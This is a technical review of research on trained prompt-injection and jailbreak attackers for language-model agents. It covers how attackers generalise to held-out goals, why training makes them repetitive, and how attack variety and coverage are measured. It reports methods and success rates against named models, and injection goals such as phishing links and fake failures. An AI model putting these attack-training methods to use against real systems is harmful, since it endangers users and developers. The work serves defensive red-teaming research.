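### Injection goals and user tasks

An attacker for a tool-using agent, written π(x | g, u), receives an injection goal g, which is what it should trick the agent into doing, and the user's task u. A test can use a goal or a task that the attacker was not trained on.

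Suppose a tester has ten goals and ten user tasks, which make 100 pairs, and holds out 20 pairs at random. Each goal and each task will still appear in about eight of the 80 training pairs, so the attacker will have practiced on nearly every goal and task in the held-out pairs. Holding out whole goals, tasks or environments is a much harder test.

In one of two tests of the fixed strings from its five banking pairs, *Learning to Inject* combined a single malicious goal with all 16 user tasks in the banking environment. The targets did not include GPT-5-nano, which the strings were trained against. On GPT-4o-mini, the strings succeeded in 45.0% of single attempts, compared with 22.9% for the shared attacker RL-Hammer. On three other targets, neither method exceeded 8%. Little in this test was new apart from the targets, since two of the five source pairs had used the same malicious goal.

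The other test used eight pairs from all four AgentDojo environments. The strings did better on it than on the banking test for every target that was in both, even though six of the pairs came from environments the strings were not trained on. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, their success rate was 55.8%, compared with 1.7% in the banking test. The eight pairs were evidently easier for other reasons, so differences in difficulty can completely hide the effect of novelty. To isolate that effect, a tester would have to compare two attackers on the same scenarios, with only one of the attackers trained on them.

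The researchers had trained the strings to leave the user's own task intact, but this worked less well in the new environments. In the banking test, GPT-4o-mini completed about as many user tasks under attack as without one. On the eight pairs in the new environments, its completion rate fell from 75% to 37.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to 6.7%.

### From one dataset to twelve others

*PISmith* trains an attacker that writes a new injection for each scenario. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections. They then tested the attacker on 13 datasets, 12 of them new, with tasks that included answering questions from search results, summarizing long reports and completing code. The malicious goals were of the same four kinds in training and testing (phishing links,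 advertising, false denials of access and fake technical failures), so the test mainly measured how well the attacker handled new contexts.

With one attempt, the attacker succeeded 94% of the time on the dataset it was trained on and an average of 86% of the time on the other 12. Its lowest rate, 61%, was on questions about long documents where the user had asked for only the answer. With ten attempts, it succeeded at least 99% of the time on every dataset.

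RL-Hammer, trained on the same 100 examples, fell from 78% to 46%, and to 1% on the long-document questions. How well an attacker handles scenarios it was not trained on therefore depends on the training method as well as on the scenarios. PISmith's training encourages the attacker to keep its output varied while successes are rare, which may stop it from settling too early on attacks that work on only a few examples.

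More varied training data also helped. Training on 300 examples from three datasets raised the average success rate of single attempts across all 13 datasets from 87% to 99%. The two added datasets were also in the test, but raising the success rate on all three training datasets to 100% would have added only about 4 points to the average, so most of the gain must have come from the other ten.

### A test that includes the training scenarios

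The results on AgentDojo are harder to interpret because the test may have included training pairs. The researchers trained the attacker on seven of the 14 malicious goals in the workspace environment, each paired with all the user tasks there, and tested it on the full benchmark. The workspace environment accounts for 560 of AgentDojo's 949 pairs of goals and user tasks. If the test covered all 949, 280 were training pairs, another 280 combined new goals with familiar user tasks, and only 389 came from new environments.

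On GPT-4o-mini, 62% of single attempts succeeded. Even if every attempt on the training pairs worked, at least 46% of the rest must have succeeded too, so the attacker clearly learned something it could apply to other pairs. But total success in the workspace environment would account for 59 of the 62 points, so the success rate in the new environments could be as low as about 7%, although it may be much higher.

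On GPT-5-nano, the attack success rate (ASR) was 24%. An attacker that succeeded in 81% of attempts on the training pairs and in none on other pairs would also score 24%. With ten attempts, the ASR was 38%, which implies an ASR of at least 12% on pairs outside the training set.

The evidence became stronger when the researchers added GitHub tasks from another benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and more open-ended, to the training data. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against GPT-5-nano rose from 24% to 52% with a single attempt and from 38% to 75% with ten. The 280 workspace pairs used in training can account for at most 30 points of the 52%, so at least 32% of single attempts on the other pairs must have succeeded. The added tasks increased both the amount and the variety of training data, so the contribution of each is unclear. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a much broader range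 of environments, and Wallace and colleagues report that it also works in environments held out from training.

### Seen and held-out examples under the same conditions

A more direct way to measure the drop is to change only the examples and keep the goal, type of context and measure the same. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) did this in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, while testing two defenses against injection. Both defenses train the target to treat a prompt containing an injection like the clean version. One matches the target's internal activations on the two prompts, and the other matches its outputs.

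For each target and defense, they trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter attacker on 100 instruction-following examples. The attacker's goal was always to make the target begin its response with a particular word, which a program could check. They then gave the attacker eight attempts on each of the 100 training examples and each of 108 held-out examples. The table shows its attack success rate (ASR).

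| Target | Activation defense, seen | Activation defense, held-out | Output defense, seen | Output defense, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73% | 63% | 92% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 59.3% | 95% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 50.2% | 49.5% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32% | 37% | 52% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 99% | 96.3% | 100% | 98.1% |

The average falls only from about 70% to 68%. The largest drops are 10 and 11 points, both on Qwen3 1.7B, while the attackers on GPT-OSS 20B did about 5 points better on held-out examples. With roughly 100 examples in each group, differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Only the drop from 92% to 80.6% is clearly larger than expected, and one such result among ten comparisons is not surprising. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for Phi and Gemma, including 100% for Gemma on held-out examples under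 both defenses.)

Shah and colleagues also trained jailbreak attackers on 15 harmful behaviors and held out 85 others. Each behavior is a different goal, and the results vary much more. Against Phi-4-reasoning with the output defense, the attacker succeeded on 67% of the seen behaviors (about 10 of 15) but only 6% of the held-out ones (about 5 of 85). This gap is too large to be chance. Against Qwen3 1.7B with the activation defense, the attacker succeeded on none of the seen behaviors and 14% of the held-out ones. This difference could be chance, because an attacker with a true success rate of 14% on both sets would still fail on all 15 seen behaviors about 10% of the time.

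### When one strategy works everywhere

The drop for injection attackers may have been small because the goal never changed, so a single well-chosen text could have worked on most of the examples, seen or unseen. An attacker that always writes the same kind of text has π(x | s) = π(x), which means the scenario has no influence on its attacks, but it can still do very well on held-out scenarios.

In *Learning to Inject*, the attacker repeatedly produced variations of one nonsensical string during training, which the researchers suspect came from examples in its instructions. The most effective variant worked on 70 of the 949 AgentDojo pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target and on 53 with GPT-4o-mini. The 70 successes against Gemini probably reflect a single weakness in the target.

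The instructions used to train *PISmith*'s attacker on the question-answering examples already prescribe one generic framing for the injection, so much of the attacker's success on the 12 new datasets probably comes from variations on that framing. The framing alone is not enough, since an attacker trained with standard GRPO and the same instructions averaged only 5% on the 13 datasets.

Suppose a generic attack breaks 400 of the office assistant's 500 scenarios. The tester has found a serious problem, because an outsider could use it almost anywhere, and repairing the weakness might fix all 400 failures. But the tester still doesn't know whether the calendar tool accepts entries too readily or the assistant mishandles contracts. The tester may find such weaknesses only after the developer has blocked the generic attack.

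A tester can check for this by swapping attacks between scenarios that have the same goal. If attacks written for one scenario work just as well in another, the attacker gains nothing from reading the scenario. The comparison with RL-Hammer on eight pairs is a rough version of this check. RL-Hammer wrote a separate attack for each pair, while *Learning to Inject* used each of its strings unchanged on all eight, attached to a standard message stating the goal. The fixed strings usually did better, so RL-Hammer gained no clear advantage from tailoring its attacks.

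A high success rate also may not mean that the attacks are useful for training a more robust target. *PIPETTE* (2026), which trained targets on attacks from RL-Hammer and PISmith, warns that better red-teaming results do not always lead to better defenses. This is possibly because many of the additional successes repeat an attack the target has already learned to resist.

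## Why trained attackers repeat themselves, and the remedies

Many trained attackers end up writing a few similar attacks over and over, which researchers call mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of similar attacks that work, and a collapsed attacker has dropped most of the modes it could have used. In an early example, the most aggressive attacker of Perez and colleagues put the same word in 78% of its questions. It was also their most successful attacker, which fits a common pattern: the training that makes an attacker stronger tends to make it narrower. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points to the same pattern in models trained to reason, which solve more problems than their untrained versions when allowed a few attempts but fewer when allowed many.

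### How small differences in reward become large differences in frequency

Part of the cause is the objective itself. With a KL penalty, the best possible attacker writes each attack with a probability proportional to π_ref(x | s) · exp(R(x, s) / β). For two attacks in the same scenario, the ratio of their probabilities is therefore

π*(x₁ | s) / π*(x₂ | s) = [ π_ref(x₁ | s) / π_ref(x₂ | s) ] · exp( (R₁ − R₂) / β ).

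Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two attacks, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and β = 0.02. A perfectly trained attacker then writes the first attack exp(5), or about 148, times as often as the second. But the second attack works four times out of five, so the developer would want to know about it too. An attacker that sampled in proportion to reward would write the first attack only 1.125 times as often as the second.

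GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that collapse is often the correct solution to the objective, so a better training algorithm would not prevent it. They give β = 0.001 as an example of weak regularization. At that value, if the reference model gives two outputs equal probability, a reward difference of 0.01 makes the higher-reward output about 22,000 times as likely as the other under the optimal policy.

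Raising β evens out the frequencies but weakens the attacker. At β = 0.5 the ratio in the example falls to 1.22, but training then favors an attack that always succeeds over one that always fails by a factor of only about 7.

When the two attacks earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so they keep the ratio they had under the reference model. If the reference model writes attack A once in 100 texts and attack B once in 100,000, A stays 1,000 times as likely as B, however small β is. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness directly, avoids this bias because it doesn't use a reference model, but it still turns small differences in reward into exponential differences in frequency.

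*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every text the reference model could write keeps a nonzero probability. This is correct but doesn't help a tester much. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 and β = 0.02, the weaker attack appears once for every 3.3 million appearances of the stronger one.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Two attacks are equally likely at the optimum if R + β log π_ref is the same for both. Their method picks a good output that the reference model is likely to produce, then raises the rewards of other good outputs until this sum is the same for all of them. At β = 0.02, attack B in the last example would need an extra reward of about 0.14. Failed attacks get no increase, so they stay rare. The method increased variety without lowering quality in tests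 on language models and on a model that designs molecules. They did not test it on attackers.

### How early successes crowd out other attacks

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran forever. In practice it stops much earlier, and the attacker learns only from the attacks it happened to write. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed an idealized model that chooses among fixed outcomes and learns to maximize its average reward. The ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes changes at the rate

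d/dt log( p₁ / p₂ ) = p₁ A₁ − p₂ A₂,

where p is an outcome's current probability and A is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Since p multiplies A, the more common of two equally good outcomes gets the bigger push.

Suppose an attacker writes attack A 10% of the time, attack B 5% of the time, and a useless attack the other 85%, and that A and B always succeed. According to the equation, by the time the useless attack is down to 10% of the output, A is about seven times as common as B. When it is down to 1%, A is about 21 times as common, and B makes up only 4% of the output, less than before training even though it always succeeds.

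Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is true if the attacker is trained on reward alone. A KL penalty limits the collapse, because at the optimum A and B would return to their original ratio of 2 to 1. When β is small, though, the penalty pulls them back only weakly.

GRPO, which compares each attack with others written for the same goal, makes the repetition worse. An attack that the attacker writes once in 1,000 texts appears in only about 1% of groups of 12. If it appears and succeeds, but the other 11 attacks succeed too, every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce the new attack. *Beyond Mode Collapse* reports that methods like GRPO concentrate on a solution once they have found it and stop exploring alternatives. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) warns that strict rewards at the start of training can trap the attacker in this way. Its first stage therefore rewards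 attacks for fitting the goal and for differing from the others in their group.

Sinha and colleagues correct the imbalance by dividing each reward by the outcome's share of the group. If eight of 12 attacks are copies of A and one is B, and all nine succeed, each copy of A earns 1.5 and B earns 12. In theory, the attacker then learns to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled in one of them, while the corrected version found them all. The corrected version's distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for ordinary GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

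Training an attacker this way would require a rule for when two attacks count as the same. Attacks rarely match word for word, so if only exact copies counted, the correction would have almost no effect.

### Paying the attacker for novelty

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) rewards the attacker for writing attacks unlike its earlier ones. It adds an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards to the usual objective. One falls as an attack shares more word sequences with all the attacks written so far in training. The other falls as the attack's meaning gets closer to theirs, measured by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If the attacker keeps writing attack A, the reward for A shrinks until a less successful but newer attack B has a higher total reward, and training moves on to B.

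The attacker, a GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters, tried to elicit responses that a classifier would score as toxic. Novelty rewards made its attacks more varied without lowering their success rate when the target was another GPT-2 that continued movie reviews. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the rewards also raised the success rate, probably because the attacker explored more widely.

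Simpler methods did worse. A higher β increased variety but reduced success. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes each token choice more random, gave much less variety than the novelty rewards. The entropy bonus alone helped only slightly.

The attacker found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic responses, to give responses the classifier labeled toxic. The four examples in the paper are not very convincing. In each, a harmless question gets a confused answer, such as the claim that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier assigns a 51% to 94% probability of toxicity. Some of the attacker's varied prompts may therefore be different ways to trigger the classifier's mistakes.

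Later tests of novelty rewards were less favorable. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used them to train one attacker against Gemma 2B and another against Llama 2 7B, and neither wrote a successful attack. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weight of the novelty rewards needs tuning, since too high a weight makes the attacker favor novelty over success.

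The two studies also measured different things. Hong and colleagues counted all attacks written during training, whereas Lee and colleagues sampled from the attacker after training. Novelty rewards keep an attacker moving from one kind of attack to the next during training, but the record of earlier attacks is used only to compute the reward and isn't included in the attacker's input. Once training stops, the attacker may keep repeating the kind of attack it was writing last. Novelty rewards may therefore be better for collecting attacks than for training a reusable attacker.

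An attacker can also earn a novelty reward by rewording an old idea. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains attacker and target against each other, compared three attackers that differed only in how training encouraged randomness. The researchers read the attacks and found that neither of the two methods meaningfully restored variety. An entropy bonus mostly changed the phrasing, and setting it too high made the output too random. *PIPETTE* reports that attackers can satisfy diversity rewards by finding new wording for a few strategies, so both it and *CoFiBreak* (2026) reward new strategies instead.

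### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues changed what the attacker aims for. They trained it as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* had already used this technique. Training minimizes

( log Z + log π_θ(x) − log R(x) )²,

where R(x) is a positive reward and Z is an estimate of the total reward of all possible texts, which the program learns along with the attacker. The loss is zero for every text only when π_θ(x) = R(x) / Z. If the attacker writes an attack more often than this, training makes the attack less likely, even if it always succeeds.

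The loss can also be computed for any text, even text the current attacker would rarely write. Lee and colleagues therefore trained partly on a store of earlier attacks and partly on new ones sampled at varying temperatures. Early discoveries stay in the training data after the attacker has shifted to other attacks, which helps keep rare attacks from being crowded out.

Sampling attacks strictly in proportion to reward can produce mostly weak ones, because weak attacks vastly outnumber strong ones. Suppose 1,000 possible attacks have a reward of 0.9 and a million have a reward of 0.01. The strong attacks would make up only 8% of samples. Squaring the rewards first raises this to 89%, while an attack with a reward of 0.9 goes from 1.125 to only 1.27 times as likely to be sampled as one with a reward of 0.8.

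The reward used by Lee and colleagues works similarly. It is roughly the classifier's toxicity score raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by the text's probability under the reference model raised to the power 1/γ, where γ is also adjustable. If two texts are equally probable under the reference model and have toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio of their rewards is 1.125 to 1 at β = 1 and about 3 to 1 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02 it is about 360 to 1, which is more lopsided than under the ordinary objective. A GFlowNet's target distribution can therefore be collapsed too. Lee and colleagues note that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. The practical advantages of GFlowNets come from the choice of reward and from training on stored attacks.

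In the experiments, β was hard to set. Depending on its value, the GFlowNet attacker lost either much of its variety or much of its success. Against targets with safety training, where few attacks earn a high reward, its success rate fell sharply.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every first-stage attack that passed thresholds for both toxicity and natural language, then fine-tuned the original model on this collection. Every attack in the collection gets equal weight, whether it scored 0.8 or 0.9.

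Refitting the attacker raised its success rate against Gemma 2B from 11.6% to 85.2%. An attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98.5%, but its attacks were almost identical to one another, and they failed completely on nine of ten other models. The refitted attacker's success rate on those ten models ranged from 23% to 77%, which is further evidence that its attacks were more varied.

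Refitting adds little to the training time. In a test against Llama 2 7B, it took about two hours after nearly 42 hours of GFlowNet training. But refitting can only spread probability over attacks found in the first stage. In that test, the GFlowNet produced 9,021 attacks for refitting, while an attacker trained with novelty rewards produced none.

### Making GFlowNet training stable

The GFlowNet loss depends on Z, a sum over every text the attacker could write. No program can compute this sum, and according to Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, poor estimates of it make training unstable and can themselves cause mode collapse. Their method compares two attacks at a time and minimizes

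[ log( π_θ(x₁) / π_θ(x₂) ) − log( R(x₁) / R(x₂) ) ]².

Z cancels out, so for attacks with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is zero when the attacker is 1.125 times as likely to write the first as the second. The program compares every pair of attacks in a batch, which takes little extra computation because it reuses the same probabilities and rewards.

Pairwise comparison makes noise a bigger problem, since both rewards depend on random responses and an imperfect classifier. Kwon and colleagues therefore ignore pairs whose rewards differ by less than a threshold.

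They also replaced the factor for the reference model's probability with a filter. The factor keeps the attacker from writing gibberish that fools the classifier, but it also favors whatever the reference model already tends to write. The filter uses only the few least likely tokens in an attack. If they are too unlikely on average, the attack gets no reward. Otherwise it keeps its full reward, so an unusual but fluent attack is no longer at a disadvantage.

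Kwon and colleagues trained attackers with 1.5 billion parameters against a target of the same size, Qwen2.5 1.5B. They sampled 1,024 attacks from each attacker and grouped the successful ones by the similarity of their embeddings.

| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Groups of similar successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the instructions | 2.5% | 21 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
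| Novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| Original GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced more than 900 successful attacks, but they fell into only three groups. Jailbreak-R1 rarely succeeded but hardly repeated itself, with about 75 successes in 75 groups. The researchers used this larger model as published, without training it on this target. The original GFlowNet apparently lacked the refitting stage, which might have given it more groups.

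The fluency filter accounts for much of the gain. Without any constraint on the language, both the original loss and the pairwise loss led to gibberish and no successful attacks. With the reference model's probability in the reward, the original loss produced 14 groups and the pairwise loss produced 20. With the new filter, they produced 67 and 108, and ignoring pairs with similar rewards brought the pairwise version to 121. For the original GFlowNet, changing the filter therefore added 53 groups, and then changing the loss added another 41.

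The number of groups depends on how similar two attacks must be to count as the same kind. *CoFiBreak* also points out that embeddings are sensitive to an attack's subject, so the same trick applied to two subjects can look like two kinds of attack. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second test in which they fine-tuned copies of the target to refuse the attacks found by one method, then attacked them with another. On the copy trained to refuse the original GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded. On the copy trained to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, 0.03% of the original's succeeded. Stable-GFlowNet had evidently found most of the attacks the original had found, along with others it had missed.

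Its results are less stable on other targets. Against Llama 3.2 3B, its average success rate over repeated trials was 15%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

Both GFlowNet attackers look for anything that draws a harmful response and are not given a particular goal. These experiments therefore do not show whether an attacker can produce equally varied attacks for a goal the tester chooses.

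### Varied goals and a record of earlier attempts

Giving each scenario its own goal and judge should force the attacker to vary its attacks, because a single text can't achieve every goal. OpenAI's method in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) is built on this idea. A language model first invents thousands of goals or extracts them from existing data. For each goal, it writes a yes-or-no question that a judge uses to decide whether an attack succeeded.

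The attacker receives the goal and a simple example attack, which usually fails. It earns a higher reward if its first attack resembles this example. Because the examples vary, this helps keep attacks for different goals distinct.

An attacker given different goals can still reuse one strategy by fitting many subjects into the same template. Beutel and colleagues therefore let the attacker make five attempts per goal during training. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and whether they succeeded, and from the second attempt on, its reward also depends on how much the new attack differs from the most similar earlier one. Li and colleagues instead use Frank-Wolfe rounds, which penalize attacks that earlier attackers would write.

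One version compares attacks only by style. The program identifies the part of the embeddings that reflects the goals in the batch and removes it from each attack's embedding. What remains should mostly reflect how the attack works, so changing only the subject no longer earns much reward.

The total reward multiplies the scores for success, for resemblance or difference, and for length. Multiplying discourages the attacker from raising one score by letting another fall, as it might if the scores were added.

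The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. For jailbreaks, Beutel and colleagues trained on 5,000 goals and tested on 654 others, with ten attempts at each. The table shows averages over three training runs. Variety is the average distance between embeddings, so identical attacks would score 0.

| Attacker | Attempts that succeeded | Overall variety | Variety in style |
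|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Repeated attempts, style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Each increase in stylistic variety reduced the attacker's success somewhat. The results for novelty rewards varied greatly between training runs, and the attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite their scores.

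These success rates only measure how often OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the response as harmful. The judge found that 15% of single attempts and 3% of repeated attempts achieved their specific goal. The reward combined both judgments, but the attackers mostly learned to get responses flagged regardless of the goal, so they were weak as amortized attackers for specific goals.

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers to place prompt injections in web pages. The question about the goal was the only measure of success, so the attacker could not ignore it. They then tested the attackers on held-out goals, with injections in the output of other tools. The untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts, the one trained on single attempts in 32%, and the one trained on repeated attempts in 42%. Comparing only style lowered the rate to 35% but raised variety in style from 0.50 to 0.62. The differences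 between the trained versions are uncertain because results varied a lot from run to run.

This method suits a frozen attacker better than novelty rewards do, because the attacker receives its earlier attempts as input and can keep avoiding them after training ends. In both tests, attacks became more varied over the ten attempts, although training had used only five. Attackers trained on single attempts did not benefit from seeing their earlier attacks, even when the instructions asked for something different.

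### Keeping an archive instead of training an attacker

Quality-diversity search stores different kinds of attack separately so that one attack can't displace all the others. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to language models without training an attacker. Its archive is a grid of ten harm categories by ten attack styles, with one attack in each of the 100 cells.

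At each step, the program picks an attack from the archive and a cell to improve, favoring cells whose attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to fit that cell's harm and style. The target responds to the new attack, and a judge compares this response with the target's response to the cell's current attack. The cell keeps the attack that drew the more harmful response. An attack with a success rate of 0.9 can therefore replace one with a rate of 0.8 only if both belong to the same cell.

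After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against two less robust models. The method did worse when each new attack started from scratch instead of from one in the archive, so attacks for one kind of harm evidently help find attacks for another.

The archive can still fill up with near-copies, because one attack may fit several cells. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard a rewritten attack that is too similar to the one it came from. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the attacks overlapped far more in their wording. Archives thus face the same trade-off between strength and variety as trained attackers, although the loss in success rate was small here.

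The measured success rate also depends on which classifier judges the attacks. In a test with 100 specific harmful behaviors, one classifier counted successful attacks for 41 of them and another for seven. By either count, the method beat PAIR, which searches separately for each scenario, when both used the same model to write attacks.

Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) obtained much weaker results from the original method in *RainbowPlus*. Only 54% of its attacks worked on Ministral 8B in one test, and only 3% worked on Gemma 2 9B in another. This may be partly because they used a model with 3 billion parameters to write the attacks, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues used one with 70 billion. An archive cannot make up for a model that writes poor attacks, and the search does not improve that model.

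Dang and colleagues' version keeps every attack in a cell that scores above a threshold. It collected 10,418 attacks against Ministral 8B, compared with 100 for the original. In the same two tests, the best attack from each cell succeeded 96% and 89% of the time. Variety was about the same as for the original method, but the researchers measured it using only one attack per cell, so the result does not show how varied the full collection is.

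Paulus and colleagues argued that the grid also limits what the search can find. In the comparison by Kwon and colleagues, 66% of Rainbow Teaming's attacks succeeded, and they fell into 33 groups. Some repetition was unavoidable because the researchers had to combine several runs over the same harms and styles to get 1,024 attacks. After they fine-tuned the target to refuse Rainbow Teaming's attacks, 83% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still worked.

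Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on attacks from 12 archives. The success rate of attacks from three held-out archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, but another 2,000 steps of search against the fine-tuned model produced attacks that succeeded 39% of the time. A tester could avoid some of that search by training an attacker on the archive, since Lee and colleagues' refitting stage needs only a varied collection of successful attacks.

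## Measuring how many kinds of failure have been found

A developer who wants to repair a target needs to know how many of its weaknesses the attacker has found. Most studies instead measure how much the attacks differ from one another, which is easier.

Suppose the office assistant has ten weaknesses. One attacker writes 500 differently worded attacks that all exploit the same weakness, so its variety is high but its coverage is only 10%. Another writes ten nearly identical attacks, one for each weakness, so its variety is low but its coverage is complete. Coverage matters more to the developer, but calculating it requires a complete list of the weaknesses, and a developer with that list wouldn't need the attacker. Researchers use variety as a substitute because they can measure it from the attacks alone.

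Counting the strategies among successful attacks comes closer to coverage. It is still not the same thing, because two strategies may exploit one weakness.

### How one strategy can look like many

Word-overlap measures such as BLEU compare the short word sequences that two texts share. Embedding measures compare the texts' embeddings. The usual distance is

1 − cos(v₁, v₂),

where the cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

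Suppose two injections use the same strategy of pretending that the user's task is already finished, but one imitates an office memo and the other a program's status report. If they share no word sequences, a word-overlap measure rates them as completely different. An embedding measure recognizes synonyms, but adding an unrelated paragraph to one text still increases the distance. *PIPETTE* reports that RL-Hammer tried both kinds of measure as rewards, and that its attacker earned them by changing its wording and capitalization or adding irrelevant text while reusing the same strategy.

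The measures can also make the opposite error, scoring two injections with different strategies as similar because both contain the same email address and account number.

An imperfect measure of variety can still be useful during training. Casper and colleagues rewarded an attacker for prompts that were far apart in the embeddings of its target, GPT-2-xl. The target gave toxic responses to 31% of the attacker's prompts, whereas under 1% of the text it produced without them was toxic. When the researchers removed the variety reward, the attacker repeated two words almost exclusively and drew no toxic responses.

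### Separating the strategy from the goal

*CoFiBreak* measures how much an attack's goal affects its embedding. The researchers had a language model combine 50 harmful goals with strategies from two published catalogs, then compared the attacks using two embedding models. With one catalog and embedding model, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 between attacks that shared both goal and strategy, 0.65 between attacks that shared only the goal, and 0.35 between attacks that shared only the strategy. In all four combinations of catalog and embedding model, changing the goal had roughly two to five times as much effect as changing the strategy.

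The average distance between attacks across many goals mostly reflects how different the goals are, because most pairs of attacks have different goals. With ten goals and ten attacks for each, 91% of pairs involve two different goals.

To correct for this, the researchers transform the embeddings to remove any information a linear classifier could use to identify the goal. Beutel and colleagues made a similar correction when they rewarded variety in style. The table shows the effect for six of the ten attackers in the comparison, using goals from AdvBench. Identical attacks would score 0. Crescendo uses a language model that hasn't been trained as an attacker to escalate a conversation gradually, while SEMA and TROJail are trained attackers that also write several turns.

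| Attacker | Variety, goal included | Variety, goal removed |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.305 | 0.004 |
| SEMA | 0.338 | 0.174 |
| CoFiBreak | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| TROJail | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.406 | 0.193 |
| Crescendo | 0.408 | 0.259 |

Almost all of ADV-LLM's apparent variety came from the goals. After the correction, CoFiBreak rose from a tie for fifth place among the ten attackers to first, although TROJail scored slightly higher than CoFiBreak on HarmBench (0.366 to 0.363). The corrected measure may favor CoFiBreak because its training reward used the same kind of correction, with a different embedding model. The correction is also incomplete, because it may leave information about the goal that a linear classifier cannot use.

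### Rewarding strategies and their execution

CoFiBreak rewards variety at two levels. In training, the attacker writes 28 conversation scripts for each goal, and a judge scores, from 0 to 1, the target's final response to each script. Only correctly formatted scripts that score above 0.45 can earn variety rewards.

The coarse reward concerns broad strategies. A language model reads each script and labels every turn with any of seven strategies it uses, such as role-play or a logical argument. Let p_ik be strategy k's share of the labels in script i, and let p̄_k be the average share among the eligible scripts for that goal. The reward is

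−Σ_k p_ik log p̄_k − α H(p_i),

where H(p_i) is the entropy of the script's own mix of strategies and α is 0.3. The first term favors strategies that the other scripts neglect. If role-play has an average share of 80% and logical argument 20%, a script that uses only role-play earns 0.22, and one that uses only logical argument earns 1.61. The second term slightly favors scripts that concentrate on a few strategies.

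The fine reward discourages the attacker from using the same persona, framing or format each time it uses a strategy. It compares script embeddings after removing the goal. One part of the reward measures how far a script is from the most similar eligible script for the same goal, and the other measures how far it is from the most similar scripts in recent training steps.

The researchers tested each part on 30 HarmBench goals with five attempts at each. The full method succeeded in 67% of single attempts and had a variety score of 0.26. This score includes the goal but compares only attacks that share the same goal. Removing the coarse reward lowered the figures to 57% and 0.24, while removing the fine reward instead lowered them to 60% and 0.18. Lowering the threshold from 0.45 to zero raised variety to 0.32 but cut the success rate to 41%, probably because the attacker could earn variety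 rewards for attacks that barely worked.

### Counting strategies at equal numbers of successes

An attacker with 300 successes will usually show more strategies than one with 50, even if its attacks are no more varied. The researchers therefore used rarefaction, a method ecologists use to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. They shuffled each attacker's successes 80 times and, for each n, calculated the average number of distinct strategies among the first n successes.

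The researchers counted strategies using a separate catalog of 397 narrow ones, which had played no part in the training reward. CoFiBreak had trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, and they replayed its attacks unchanged on three commercial models. At equal numbers of successes, it used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. SEMA trains only for success, so it is easy to beat on variety, but CoFiBreak also used more strategies than the four other attackers in this test.

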